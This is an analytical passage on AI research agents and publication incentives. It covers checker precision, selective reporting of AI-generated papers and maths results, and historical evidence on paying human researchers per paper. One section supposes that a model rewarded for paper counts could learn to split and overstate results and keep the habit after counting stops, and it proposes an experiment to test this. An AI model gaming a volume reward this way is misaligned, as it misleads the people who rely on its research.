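The case for volume depends on a filter, which can reject sound work or pass unsound work. Suppose agents produce 1,000 results, of which 100 are sound. A filter that passes 90% of the sound results and 20% of the unsound ones would accept 90 sound results and 180 unsound ones. Its precision, the share of accepted results that are sound, would be 33%. If it passed only 2% of the unsound results, it would accept 18 of them, and its precision would be 83%.

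In general, if a share π of all results is sound, and the checker passes a share s of the sound results and f of the unsound ones,

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

When most results are unsound, precision depends far more on f than on s. Even if the lenient checker never rejected a sound result, precision would rise only from 33% to 36%.

| Results (sound) | Checker | Sound results passed | Unsound results passed | Precision |
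|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (100) | Lenient: f = 20% | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| 1,000 (100) | Two lenient checks in a row | 81 | 36 | 69% |
| 1,000 (100) | Strict: f = 2% | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| 10,000 (100) | Strict: f = 2% | 90 | 198 | 31% |

The second row assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if both use the same language model. In the last row, the agents produce ten times as many results but no more sound ones, and even the strict checker has a precision of only 31%. More output helps only if it includes more sound results, and if the share of sound results falls, the checker has to improve.

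*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents, notes that a checker's false passes can limit the accuracy that repeated attempts achieve. An agent might keep producing results until the lenient checker accepts one. Each attempt still has the same 10% chance of being sound, so the chance that the accepted result is sound stays at 33%, however many attempts came before it.

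The Zurich papers may be a slightly easier case. If the 158 without a detected severe error were all sound, the lenient checker would have a precision of 46% and the strict one 89%. Real checkers vary widely. Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and the best one caught 71 of 100 planted errors. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), the models that detected the most defects also rejected the most sound work.

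How much precision is enough depends on how the results will be used. A precision of 33% is useful to a laboratory that will test every accepted result, because it has to test an average of three results, instead of ten, to find a sound one. It is far too low for a government that wants to act on the results without checking them. The case for volume is strongest in mathematics, where a proof assistant can check every step of a formal proof and lets almost no invalid proofs through.

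Even a perfect check for errors would not pick out the best work, because it would also pass the correct but unneeded papers that *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* warns about. The low idea scores of the Zurich papers suggest that some of them are like this. Choosing among questions before an agent starts work could help with both problems. In *HLER*, Zhu and Wang (2026) tested a system that examines a dataset before proposing questions about it. Its questions were feasible 87% of the time, compared with 41% when the same model knew only the dataset's name and a broad description of the field. A human researcher then chose which question to pursue and decided whether the finished paper was worth releasing. Each run cost $0.80 to $1.50 in model fees, not counting the researcher's time.

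## The view that the fault lies with the people and institutions that do the counting

An AI research agent doesn't need a job, a grant or a promotion, so any pressure on it to publish must come from the people who train, buy, instruct or own it. People who blame those who do the counting add that the problem should be easier to fix for agents than for human scientists.

The owner of a research agent can replace "write as many papers as the data allow" with "write one paper, and only if the results justify it", and every copy of the agent will get the new instruction at once. A developer who tests a hundred variants of an agent and keeps the best can judge them by how sound their work is instead of how many papers they publish. A university that wants fewer and better papers has a harder job, because it has to persuade hiring committees, funders and senior staff who built their careers under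 the old rules. It may also fall in the rankings while other universities keep counting papers.

However, rewriting a prompt only helps if the owner wants to do it. A lecturer who needs ten papers for a promotion will keep asking the agent for ten. On this view, the fault therefore lies with universities and funders, which decide what the lecturer gains from the tenth paper.

### The case for no longer counting papers

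In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira of Purdue University argue that the fault lies with the people and institutions that do the counting. They want institutions to stop using publication counts in hiring, promotion, grant decisions and rankings.

Gusev and Bernal Neira's main reason is that a long list of papers is no longer evidence of effort and at least some competence. A paper used to take months to produce, and its author had to understand the work in order to do it. Neither is true when agents do the work. In a few weeks, their own agents produced material for more papers than a typical researcher in their fields publishes in years. Counting papers also penalizes people who decide not to use agents, because committees will compare them with colleagues whose lists are many times longer. Many researchers already use agents without mentioning it, and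 Gusev and Bernal Neira would rather see counting fail in public, where people can discuss what should replace it.

They propose judging a result by whether it is correct, new and useful, and by what checks it has passed, regardless of who or what produced it. They also want institutions to stop penalizing people who admit to using AI. They cite thirteen experiments in which people who disclosed using AI lost more trust than people who didn't. If a longer list of outputs brings rewards and disclosure brings suspicion, an agent's owner does best by using it without saying so. Technical detection is unlikely to help, because rewording a text removes a hidden mark, and a theorem can't carry one because it isn't tied to particular wording.

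The proposal has practical drawbacks. Suppose 200 people apply for a post and each lists 20 papers. A committee can count the papers in an afternoon, but reading each one for an hour would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. Committee members can also favor a friend more easily when they judge usefulness than when they count papers. A university that stops using counts needs another way to narrow down the applicants, and applicants will adapt to that too.

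Gusev and Bernal Neira admit that they don't know what should replace credit for papers. Credit for checking seems a natural choice, since reviewers spent more than 100 million hours on journal peer review in 2020 and got little recognition for it, but a count of reviews has the same weakness as a count of papers. Someone who approves 50 papers unread appears to have done ten times as much as someone who studies five, because a signature doesn't show whether the reviewer read the paper. Gusev and Bernal Neira also doubt that many people would want a career spent checking what machines produce. Another option is to reward what only people can contribute, but nobody knows what that is, and the answer may change with each new model.

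### Submissions that nobody reports

AI developers count papers too, to show what their systems can do. Some submit an agent's papers to a conference whose reviewers don't know which papers came from an AI, and announce the acceptances. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can submit many such papers and never disclose the failures, so an acceptance reveals little about how reliably the system does good research.

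An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. A conference accepts 5% of the papers from a weak system and 50% of those from a strong one. If the weak system's developer submits 60 papers and the strong system's developer submits six, each can expect three acceptances and can announce them in the same words.

| | Weak system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a paper is accepted | 5% | 50% |
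| Papers submitted | 60 | 6 |
| Expected acceptances | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of at least one acceptance | 95% | 98% |

Suppose a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to have the strong or the weak system, then learns only that at least one of the developer's papers was accepted. The probability that the system is strong rises from 50% to just 51%. If the reader also knew that the developer had submitted exactly six papers, it would rise to 79%, because a weak system has only a 26% chance of getting at least one of six papers accepted. At the $9 per paper that Zhang and colleagues paid, hiding the difference would cost the weak system's developer about $500 in extra papers.

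Inconsistent reviewing makes repeated submissions more rewarding, because each one is another chance of a lucky review. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees reached different verdicts on roughly one paper in four, and a second run of the process would have turned down about half of the papers that the first run accepted.

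Reporting every submission helps, but a developer can still choose which papers to submit. One of the AI Scientist's three workshop papers succeeded, but people had chosen those three from 37 write-ups, so one in three isn't its success rate when it works alone.

Kirgis and colleagues avoided both kinds of selection by setting the test in advance. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' original authors to grade the results, and they rejected both. The method required several days of expert work, which limited the study to two papers.

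In the invented example, neither agent did anything wrong. The developer misled readers by leaving out a number, so a better-behaved agent would not have prevented the problem. This supports the view that the fault lies with the people who count.

### Tallies of solved problems

In mathematics, AI companies announce solved problems more often than they announce papers. Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, told the news agency AFP that the main laboratories were using mathematics to attract investment (*Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, The Star, 2026).

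The announcements grew quickly during 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten selected results on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. It put the cost of finding the solutions at about $2,000. On 1 August, Willison (2026), who writes a blog on AI, remarked that there was no news of how many problems the company had tried without success. The same list could have come from 12 attempts or 1,000. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that a newer model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but did not publish the solutions. Other companies also used mathematics to show progress, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) noted that Anthropic and Google had reported advances.

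By then, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, had declared that the companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark was harming the subject. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), was published on 11 September and had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

Their complaint would hold even if every proof were correct. They describe famous problems as landmarks. For a long time, solving one was a reliable sign that somebody had found a new idea, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and teach to students. In their words, solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A company that aims at solutions can raise its total without anyone gaining that understanding, especially if it announces results before writing them up properly or crediting earlier work. This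 is Goodhart's law applied to solved problems. The fear that the pursuit of solutions will damage mathematics itself is an example of Campbell's law. The complaint also limits the case for volume, because a proof assistant can confirm that a proof is valid without helping anyone learn from it.

Not every mathematician accepts this account. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but says that mathematicians' motives lie on a spectrum, from those who solve problems mainly to gain understanding to those who seek understanding mainly to solve problems. For the problem-solvers, a tally of solutions measures something they value in itself. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed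 before. Mathematicians already accept human proofs too long for any one person to absorb, and groups of them could interpret AI proofs in the same way.

Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that AI companies are no longer the only ones able to aim AI at famous problems, so others will do it even if the companies stop. This weakens any remedy that relies on a few companies changing their behavior, though they are still responsible for how they report their own results.

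OpenAI responded to the declaration by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians decided, with the company's agreement, to form an independent group instead. AGMAI, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, has nine unpaid members and no power over any company's decisions. Its members include Gowers and Martin Hairer, who had signed the declaration. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) stresses that no AI company takes part in the group's conversations.

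The group asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, first asks laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. It asks those that go ahead anyway to publish the prompts, time and estimated cost behind each result, and not to treat results as marketing. It also asks any laboratory that releases many results at once to explain how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve. The August announcement did not include this last number.

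A week later, OpenAI published a far larger collection. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company, by its own account, tried the model on about 4,000 problems, and that it arranged the resulting papers in 372 groups. The model solved about 9% of the problems if each group settles one, or about 18% if each paper does. Readers also need to know how hard the problems were, since a company could raise the rate by including easy ones.

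Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Such a count therefore depends heavily on how many problems the company submits, as well as on how good the model is.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the release drew on the group's recommendations. Reporting the number of attempted problems is a clear improvement on the August list, and suggests that outside pressure can change a company's reporting within weeks. However, the company did not follow the group's first request, since the results came from an internal model. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) made the same point and called the release of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship. A company can easily publish the number of attempts, but giving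 up the attempts would mean losing the results and the publicity.

### If the habit outlasts the count

A more basic objection is that the count may have a lasting effect on the agent. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so if a developer rewards a model for the number of papers it produces, it may learn to split results routinely. Deleting the count from the prompt would not undo that training. Most owners of agents rent the underlying model and can't retrain it, so a university that stopped counting papers could still receive three when one would be enough.

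Even without any reward for volume, AI research agents could learn to split studies into several papers. Language models learn from published papers, many of which people wrote while institutions were counting their publications. If those papers often report only a small part of a larger study, a model may do the same. Developers who train new models on the output of old ones could then pass the habit on.

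People who blame those doing the counting can reply that somebody still chose the reward and the training material. Developers also replace their models within months, whereas a professor may stay in a post for decades. But people who reply this way give up part of their original claim, because retraining a model takes far more money and skill than editing a prompt, and few owners can do it.

Researchers could test how much this matters by training two copies of one model on the same research tasks with the same amount of computing. One copy's reward would rise with the number of accepted papers, and the other's would depend on a grade for its whole body of work. Both would then receive 100 new datasets, each with enough material for one good paper, and a prompt that doesn't mention the number of papers. Experts who didn't know which copy wrote each paper would check for split, repeated and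 overstated results.

If the copies wrote 180 and 105 papers, the habit of splitting results would have persisted after the counting stopped. The researchers could then add an instruction not to split results. If the 180 fell to about 105, with no more overstatement than before, owners could fix the problem themselves, much as the original argument says. If it stayed near 180, developers would have to fix it, and the amount of retraining needed to remove the habit would show how difficult that is.

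Evidence from ordinary use could also help. If one model produces many more fragments for owners who face publication counts than for other owners, the owners' incentives matter. If different models produce very different numbers of fragments from the same data and prompt, training matters too, and changing how universities count publications would not be enough.

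## Whether paying for papers made human research worse

All three views draw on what happened to human researchers. Since the late 1980s, several governments and many universities have tied money or promotion to publications. Each new rule is a natural experiment, because researchers can compare output before and after it, or compare the people it covered with those it didn't. Most studies of these rules count papers and the citations they received. Citations are a rough guide to quality, since authors also cite work they think is wrong, but few other measures cover whole countries over decades.

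### Australia's flat rate for every paper

The best-known case is Australia, where in 1995 the government added publications to the formula that divided part of its research money among universities. In later years a book counted as five units, and a book chapter, refereed article or refereed conference paper as one, no matter where it appeared. Butler calculated that each unit brought a university 761 Australian dollars in 1996 and 3,307 in 2002, by which time the government distributed far more of its research funding by formula (*What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?*, 2004). The money went to universities, but many passed it on to the departments, or even the individuals, who had earned it (Butler, *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas*, 2003).

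Linda Butler, of the Australian National University, sorted the journals in the Science Citation Index, a large database of scientific papers, into quarters by average citations per paper. The table shows how Australian universities' share of the world's papers changed in each quarter of the journals.

| Journals | 1981–85 to 1988–92 | 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
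| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

The number of indexed papers from these universities rose from 37,721 in 1988–92 to 60,014 in 1996–2000. Butler looked for other explanations, but new universities accounted for less than a third of the growth, and staff numbers rose no faster than before. Hospitals, government agencies and the national research organization CSIRO, which the formula didn't cover, showed no similar turning point.

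This is good evidence that universities began to publish more, and that the formula probably contributed. It is weaker evidence that research got worse, because the universities' share of the most cited quarter also rose by 28%. Some people called the figures good news for that reason. Butler objected that the government had meant the formula to reward quality, which a count of papers does not measure. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show whether Australian research got worse.

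The claim that research did suffer rests mainly on citations. Butler reports in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, also from 2003, that Australia's share of indexed papers had risen by 25% in a decade. Over roughly the same period, its citation impact fell from sixth among 11 wealthy countries in 1988 to tenth by 1993, and the gap to ninth place kept widening. Butler blamed a growing culture of evaluation in which funding depended on the number of papers.

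The dates are a problem for this explanation, because Australia had already dropped to tenth place two years before publications entered the formula. LabOnline's *The performance of Australian science*, an article about an earlier report by Butler, similarly reports that Australia's citations rose in line with its publications during the 1990s, but that the country did not regain the ground it had lost in the second half of the 1980s.

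### Two readings of the Australian figures

Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, used a longer data series and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that Australia's share of the world's papers and the quality of its research both rose after the country introduced evaluation and performance-based funding. They argue that any effect paying for output had on quality was positive. Two of the three also wrote the Swedish study that supports the case for volume.

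The *Journal of Informetrics* published several replies in the same issue, including Butler's own, *What happens when the Australian context is misunderstood*. In another reply, *When social scientists disagree*, Martin (2017) asked how two analyses of the same country could differ so much.

The answer depends partly on when universities are assumed to have started responding to the incentive. Some universities adopted their own research strategies in the late 1980s. Universities began reporting their publications in 1993, the formula included them from 1995, and the payments for 1996 depended on papers from 1993 and 1994. Butler and Diana Hicks, another of the commentators, pointed out that universities can respond to an incentive before it officially begins. A response that began around 1990 could explain the fall in Australia's ranking. But if the response began in 1995, most of the fall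 came too early to be a result of the incentive, and any later recovery counts in the policy's favor.

The result also depends on whether one measures average or total impact. Suppose a country publishes 100 papers, with 40 in the most cited quarter of journals and 30, 20 and 10 in the next three. Papers in these quarters receive an average of 10, 5, 3 and 1 citations. If the numbers of papers then grow by the percentages in the right-hand column of Butler's table, total citations rise by 29%, but the average per paper falls from 6.2 to 5.8. The country publishes more good papers, but a larger share of its papers are weak. Butler's concern about declining impact fits the average, while a supporter of volume would look at the total. But this can't explain the whole dispute, because van den Besselaar and colleagues say that quality rose as well.

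A country can also fall in a ranking without its own papers getting worse, if other countries improve. The databases change too. In *An Australian "productivity boom"?* (2018), Anne-Wil Harzing raises the possibility that a later rise in Australian output partly reflected the expansion of the database, and doubts that the funding system was responsible. Butler reduces this problem by using shares of the world's papers, but doesn't remove it, since newly added journals may suit authors in some countries better than others.

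Measured impact also depends on how long papers have had to collect citations. Suppose every paper receives one citation a year, starting the year after publication, and we count papers and citations within the same five years. A country with steady output averages 2 citations per paper. A country whose output grows by 6% a year, about the pace of Australian universities in the 1990s, averages 1.88, because more of its papers are recent. Its impact appears 6% lower even though its papers are just as good. Butler used five-year windows like this to sort the journals. The distortion would be smaller in a comparison between countries, because output was growing elsewhere too, but a longer series gives recent papers time to catch up.

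Kaare Aagaard and Jesper Schneider replied that a causal claim requires at least that the cause come before the effect, that the two vary together, and that the researcher exclude other explanations. They and other commentators, including Jochen Gläser in *A fight on epistemological quicksand*, concluded that the available evidence could not support a causal claim in either direction.

Other explanations are easy to find. In 2000, the largest fund that used the formula weighted publications at 10% and research income at 80%, so universities had a much stronger reason to win grants than to publish more papers. In interview studies of Australian, British and Dutch researchers, Gläser and colleagues (2010) and Leišytė, Enders and de Boer (2010) found that the need for outside grants influenced researchers far more than evaluations did.

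Two other Australian studies give some support to the more favorable reading. Soo (2008), in *The effect of market-based policies on academic research performance*, examined a whole set of market reforms rather than the payment for papers alone. Soo found that universities across the sector improved their research performance between 1992 and 2004 and that the gaps between them narrowed, though the effect of the reforms seemed to fade. Campus Morning Mail's *Ranking on research output* reports that Xin Gu and Karen Blackmore studied three unnamed universities and found that they published more without any decline in the status of the journals, but three universities are too few to represent the country.

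### Norway's points for leading journals

The designers of Norway's system knew about the Australian results and tried to avoid repeating them, as Schneider explains in *Publications or Citations*. They sorted journals and book publishers into two levels. The upper level contains leading outlets that together publish about a fifth of the work in each field. A journal article earns one point at the lower level and three at the upper, and co-authors share the points.

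Suppose a researcher can write three ordinary papers in the time it takes to write one for a leading journal. The three ordinary papers earn three points in total under the Norwegian rule, the same as the one in the leading journal. Under the Australian rule, they would have earned three times as much as that one paper.

Aagaard, Bloch and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator*, found that total points rose by 82% between 2004 and 2012. The number of Norwegian papers in the Web of Science, a citation database, rose by 69%. Citation impact stayed fairly stable and was low by international standards. Paying for papers therefore brought no visible decline in quality, and no clear improvement despite the higher reward for leading journals.

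The growth had several possible causes. The number of papers in the Web of Science had begun to rise before the points system started, and Norway was also spending much more on research. Output kept growing steadily even as the value of a point fell considerably. If money had been the main cause, growth should have slowed. Aagaard and colleagues found that institutions also monitored individual researchers, set targets for them and published comparisons of their points, so pressure from managers may have mattered more than the payments.

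The increase was largest among people and institutions that had previously published little. The number of researchers with at least one publication in a year almost tripled between 2004 and 2012, while research staff grew by about 21% between 2005 and 2012. The near-tripling seems too large to fit with an 82% rise in points, so part of it may reflect changes in how institutions registered their authors. Still, the pattern suggests that counting publications may lead people who were publishing nothing to start, as well as leading productive people to publish more.

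In *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?* (2016), Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch compared Norway with Australia and argued that Norway had avoided a surge of papers in low-impact journals because its funding system took account of quality. Van den Besselaar and Sandström replied in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) that the article's own evidence contradicted its conclusions. Schneider and his colleagues then said that they had not intended a causal claim. Their comparison also depends on whether paying a flat rate for papers lowered the quality of Australian research, which is disputed. If it did not, there may have been no decline for Norway's points system to prevent.

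Denmark adopted a version of the Norwegian system. In *Performance Management at Universities*, Poul Erik Mouritzen and Niels Opstrup (2020) found that the system did not seem to have caused major changes overall, though the written comments they collected from researchers dealt almost entirely with its harmful effects on research. Such comments may be sincere but still a poor guide to what happened. Carolina Cañibano and Carmen Corona (2018) checked the publication histories of five Spanish historians who said that an evaluation system had changed how they published, and found no sign of the change.

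### Rules that changed in Britain and Spain

Britain's Research Assessment Exercise graded university departments every few years, and the grades affected their funding. For the 1992 exercise, departments had to report their total number of publications. For 1996, the assessors covered the same universities but moved from total output towards quality, judging up to four selected works per researcher.

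Henk Moed's *UK Research Assessment Exercises* (2008) follows British publications over almost 20 years. Before the 1992 exercise, researchers substantially increased the number of articles they wrote. When the assessors announced a change for the 1996 exercise, researchers gradually published more in journals with a relatively high citation impact. Between 1997 and 2000, departments raised the number of staff who counted as active researchers, partly by having more people co-author papers, without a matching increase in the number of papers. Overall, British citation impact rose slightly.

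Moed had no comparison group of British researchers exempt from the exercise, so other changes in science may explain part of each pattern. But a single trend, such as growing competition for jobs, would not easily explain why behavior changed direction when the criteria changed. The British case is therefore better evidence than a simple rise in output would be that researchers respond to the specific thing being rewarded.

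Since 1989, a national commission in Spain has awarded salary bonuses for papers in prestigious journals, mainly those in roughly the top third of each field. In *The evolution of research activity in Spain*, Evaristo Jiménez-Contreras and colleagues (2003) found that growth in Spain's international papers then accelerated more than they could explain by other factors. Butler used this result to support the explanation for Australia. However, in *Overturning some assumptions about the effects of evaluation systems on publication performance*, Carmen Osuna, Laura Cruz-Castro and Luis Sanz-Menéndez (2011) considered more alternative causes and added a comparison group. They concluded that the evidence did not justify attributing the growth to the bonuses. This removes some of the outside support for Butler's explanation, although the comparison between Australian universities and other research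 organizations remains.

### Cash for authors

National funding for research output often reaches researchers only in part. South African universities receive a state subsidy for research output but don't have to give any of it to the researchers who produced it, according to an article in the Mail & Guardian. The University of Johannesburg passed some of the money on to them, while other universities put it into a general fund. Cash bonuses are a more direct test of the effect of paying for papers because the author knows exactly what a paper will earn.

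*Changing Incentives to Publish* (Chiara Franzoni, Giuseppe Scellato and Paula Stephan, 2011) compared countries' submissions to the journal *Science* with the rewards each country offered for publishing. Introducing cash bonuses was associated with about 46% more submissions, but not with a similar increase in accepted papers. If the bonuses caused this, they mainly gave editors and reviewers more papers to reject. The analysis accounted for research resources, international collaboration and countries' representation on the journal's editorial board. However, it could not rule out the effects of other changes that happened when the bonuses began, and it covered only one unusually selective journal.

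Chinese universities offered some of the largest bonuses. In *Publish or impoverish*, Wei Quan, Bikun Chen and Fei Shu (2017) collected 168 payment policies from 100 of these universities. The policies offered between $30 and $165,000 for a single paper in a journal indexed by the Web of Science. By 2016, the average bonus for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* was almost $44,000.

These rules paid more for some papers than for others. Researchers with a realistic chance of publishing in *Nature* had a strong reason to try, but others could earn more by writing many papers for less selective journals. If an ordinary paper earned $1,000, for example, it would take 44 of them to match one in *Nature*. A payment scale that appears to reward quality may therefore encourage most of the researchers it covers to write more papers instead of better ones.

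China's output grew enormously during these years, but so did its research spending and its number of scientists. Quan, Chen and Shu documented the payments but did not isolate their effect, so their study does not establish how much of the growth came from the bonuses.

In February 2020, China's education and science ministries told institutions to stop rewarding papers with cash and to rely less on counts of indexed papers. They wanted evaluators to judge a few representative works instead. National output kept growing, which suggests that cash was not the only thing driving it. But this is weak evidence, because the pandemic began at almost the same time, research spending kept rising, and a university could stop paying bonuses while still expecting papers from anyone who wanted a promotion.

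### Italy and the reward for citations

Italy's experience suggests that researchers can also respond to rewards for citations, which may seem better than paying for papers if such payments encourage weak papers. After a reform that began in 2010, people who wanted to become professors in the sciences first had to qualify nationally. In the 2012 round, they generally had to exceed the median of existing professors on at least two of three measures: papers, citations and the h-index. An h-index of 10 means that 10 of a researcher's papers have at least 10 citations each.

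Alberto Baccini, Giuseppe De Nicolao and Eugenio Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for signs that Italians had begun citing themselves and one another more. For each country they calculated

inwardness = citations from the country's own papers / all citations to the country's papers

A country's inwardness is the share of citations to its papers that come from papers with at least one author in the same country. Between 2000 and 2016, Italy's inwardness rose unusually fast compared with other large research countries, and the change became clear after the reform.

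International collaboration could produce a similar pattern. When an Italian and a French author write a paper together, its citations of Italian work count as coming from Italy, so more joint papers would raise Italy's inwardness without any gaming. But Italy had a low rate of international collaboration in this group, so this explanation is less likely. Baccini and colleagues thought the pattern was better explained by strategic self-citation and groups of authors citing one another.

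National totals can't show why an author cited a particular paper, and Italian groups may also have produced more work that their colleagues found useful. Still, the timing and size of the rise make gaming plausible. If Goodhart's law holds for citations too, the stable or rising impact that studies find under such a system may reflect researchers responding to the reward rather than doing better research.

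### How much the human evidence can settle

Some of the clearest responses were to rules that rewarded a particular type of publication. *The culture of orphaned texts* (Luděk Brož and Tereza Stöckelová, 2018) describes a strong increase in the Czech Republic in books that met the evaluation system's minimum criteria. Universities and departments often published their own academics' books. Other researchers found a steep rise in conference papers in the Czech social sciences. Growth in research funding could explain a general increase in publications, but not easily why academics turned to the types that earned points.

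These cases, the British changes, and the comparison between Australian universities and other research organizations support the claim that rewarding papers increases the number published. The size of the increase is uncertain because spending, staff and database coverage often grew at the same time. The claim that research gets worse as a result has much less support. Australia's decline is in dispute, Norway's citation impact hardly changed, and Britain's rose slightly.

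*Performance-based research funding and its impacts on research performance* (Shin, Shim and colleagues, 2025) is more positive. It reviewed 33 articles on 11 countries and found that performance-based funding generally improved research performance, with the best results where expert reviewers also used publication or citation data. But any weaknesses in those articles carry over to the review. It also covered systems based on expert judgement as well as those that used counts, and good results where experts read selected papers don't show that paying a fixed sum for every paper would work equally well.

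Stronger competition for research money may have different effects. In a comparison of 17 countries that its authors summarized for ScienceNordic, greater spending was associated with more high-quality research, but more competition for funding was associated with lower quality. This is also only a correlation, and it concerns competition for research money rather than payments for papers. It does suggest that even if evaluation improves research, some other policies that make researchers compete may not.

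The incentives were small, which limits what any of these cases can predict about AI research agents. Australia set aside about 5% of universities' block operating grants for research and research training. In 1996, publications determined how an eighth of the main fund was divided, or about 0.6% of the block grants. Norway distributed about 2% of university and college funding through its publication points. Researchers in both countries also needed their colleagues' respect and grant committees' approval, which gave them reasons to keep their standards up.

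A developer could make the number of papers an agent's entire reward, with none of those other pressures. The human evidence suggests that such an agent would produce more papers. It shows no clear fall in quality, but that is little reassurance because the human incentives were much weaker. Researchers also have to examine the papers themselves, because national citation figures provide very little information about whether a paper is one slice of a larger study or claims more than its data support.

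## How often people split, repeat and overstate results

Much of the evidence on how often researchers split, repeat or overstate their results comes from medicine, where outsiders can compare published articles with the trial records that regulators and public registers keep.

### One study, several papers

*Problems in the reporting of acne clinical trials* describes one trial that was published as two. A public register listed a single trial with three groups of patients. The researchers compared each of two groups with the third and published each comparison as a separate trial in the same journal supplement. Neither article mentioned the other, although a single article could easily have covered all three groups.

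Many articles on the antidepressant duloxetine are pooled analyses, which combine patients from several trials. Spielmans and colleagues presented these articles as a case study of salami slicing in 2010. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* later found one duloxetine trial in 44 publications and another in 36.

Pooling several trials in one article can be useful, for example to detect a side effect too rare to show up in a single trial. But among the pooled articles from 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator, only 12% examined whether the drug worked better than a placebo, which was the trials' original question. Of the trials with positive results, 96% had an article of their own, while 41% of the trials without positive results appeared only in pooled articles. Splitting therefore also helped to hide disappointing results. However, a drug's manufacturer gains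 from favorable articles whether or not anyone counts them, so this case is evidence that splitting happens but not that paper counts cause it.

Individual cases also can't show how common splitting is. Fanelli and Larivière (2016) tried to find out indirectly in *Researchers' Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*. If pressure to publish had led scientists to cut their work into ever smaller pieces, each scientist should be publishing more than scientists used to. They counted the papers that 41,427 researchers in North America, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand published in the first 15 years of their careers. These researchers had all begun publishing between 1900 and 1998. To avoid confusing people with the same name, the study included only researchers with at least three initials.

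The number of papers per researcher rose in recent decades, but the number of co-authors rose faster. After dividing each researcher's total by the average number of co-authors, Fanelli and Larivière found no increase in output over the century. Researchers also published slightly fewer papers as first author, usually the person who did most of the work, than researchers did in the 1950s. Fanelli and Larivière concluded that fears of a surge in salami-sliced papers were probably wrong or at least exaggerated. They suggested that scientists may have responded to pressure to publish by putting their names on one another's papers, which lengthens everyone's publication list without any extra research.

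This is good evidence against a large rise in output per person, but it doesn't rule out splitting. Suppose a study once took one person a year and produced one paper. Studies then become more demanding, so that one takes five people a year, and the team splits it into five papers that all five sign. Each member gets a fifth of the credit for each paper, which still adds up to one paper a year, even though each study now produces five. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure how much work goes into a study and how many papers come out of it. The sample also leaves out everyone who started after 1998 and everyone who stopped publishing within 15 years, some of whom may have left because they published too little.

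### Reports of the same trial

In 2004, Erik von Elm and colleagues examined duplicate reports in medicine. About 5% of the articles they traced overlapped with another article without referring to it. *Duplicate publication of articles used in meta-analysis in Korea* uses their classification, which compares the patients and outcomes in the two reports.

| Pattern | Patients | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
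| Copy | Same | Same |
| Fragmentation, or salami slicing | Same | Different |
| "Imalas" ("salami" backwards) | More than before | Same |
| Disaggregation | Fewer than before | Same |

Some of these reports are reasonable. Doctors may want results from a trial's first 200 patients before it has recruited all 500, and the later report on all 500 is then an imalas. The two reports cause harm when readers mistake them for separate trials.

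Publishing the same results twice is riskiest in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Suppose three trials find that a treatment lowers a symptom score by 10 points, and a fourth trial of the same size finds 30. The average is 15 points. If the fourth trial appears twice under different titles and nobody notices, the average rises to 18, although no new patients were studied. *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology* (2026) cites a real case in which covert duplicates made a treatment look 23% more effective than it was. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, tells its reviewers to group all reports of a study and count the study once. Reviewers have to spot the overlap from clues such as matching registration numbers, recruitment dates and authors.

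### Positive results and pressure to publish

Overstatement is harder to measure, because an outsider rarely knows what a study found. Fanelli (2010), in *Do Pressures to Publish Increase Scientists' Bias?*, used the share of positive results as a rough sign of it. He took a random sample of 1,316 papers in which American researchers reported testing a hypothesis, and recorded whether the results supported it. He then compared US states by the number of papers they produced per academic with a doctorate.

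Papers from the more productive states were more likely to report a positive result, even after Fanelli accounted for research spending, discipline and method. In several states, at least 95% of the papers supported their hypothesis. Honest researchers could hardly reach that rate, because nearly every hypothesis would have to be true and nearly every study large enough to confirm it.

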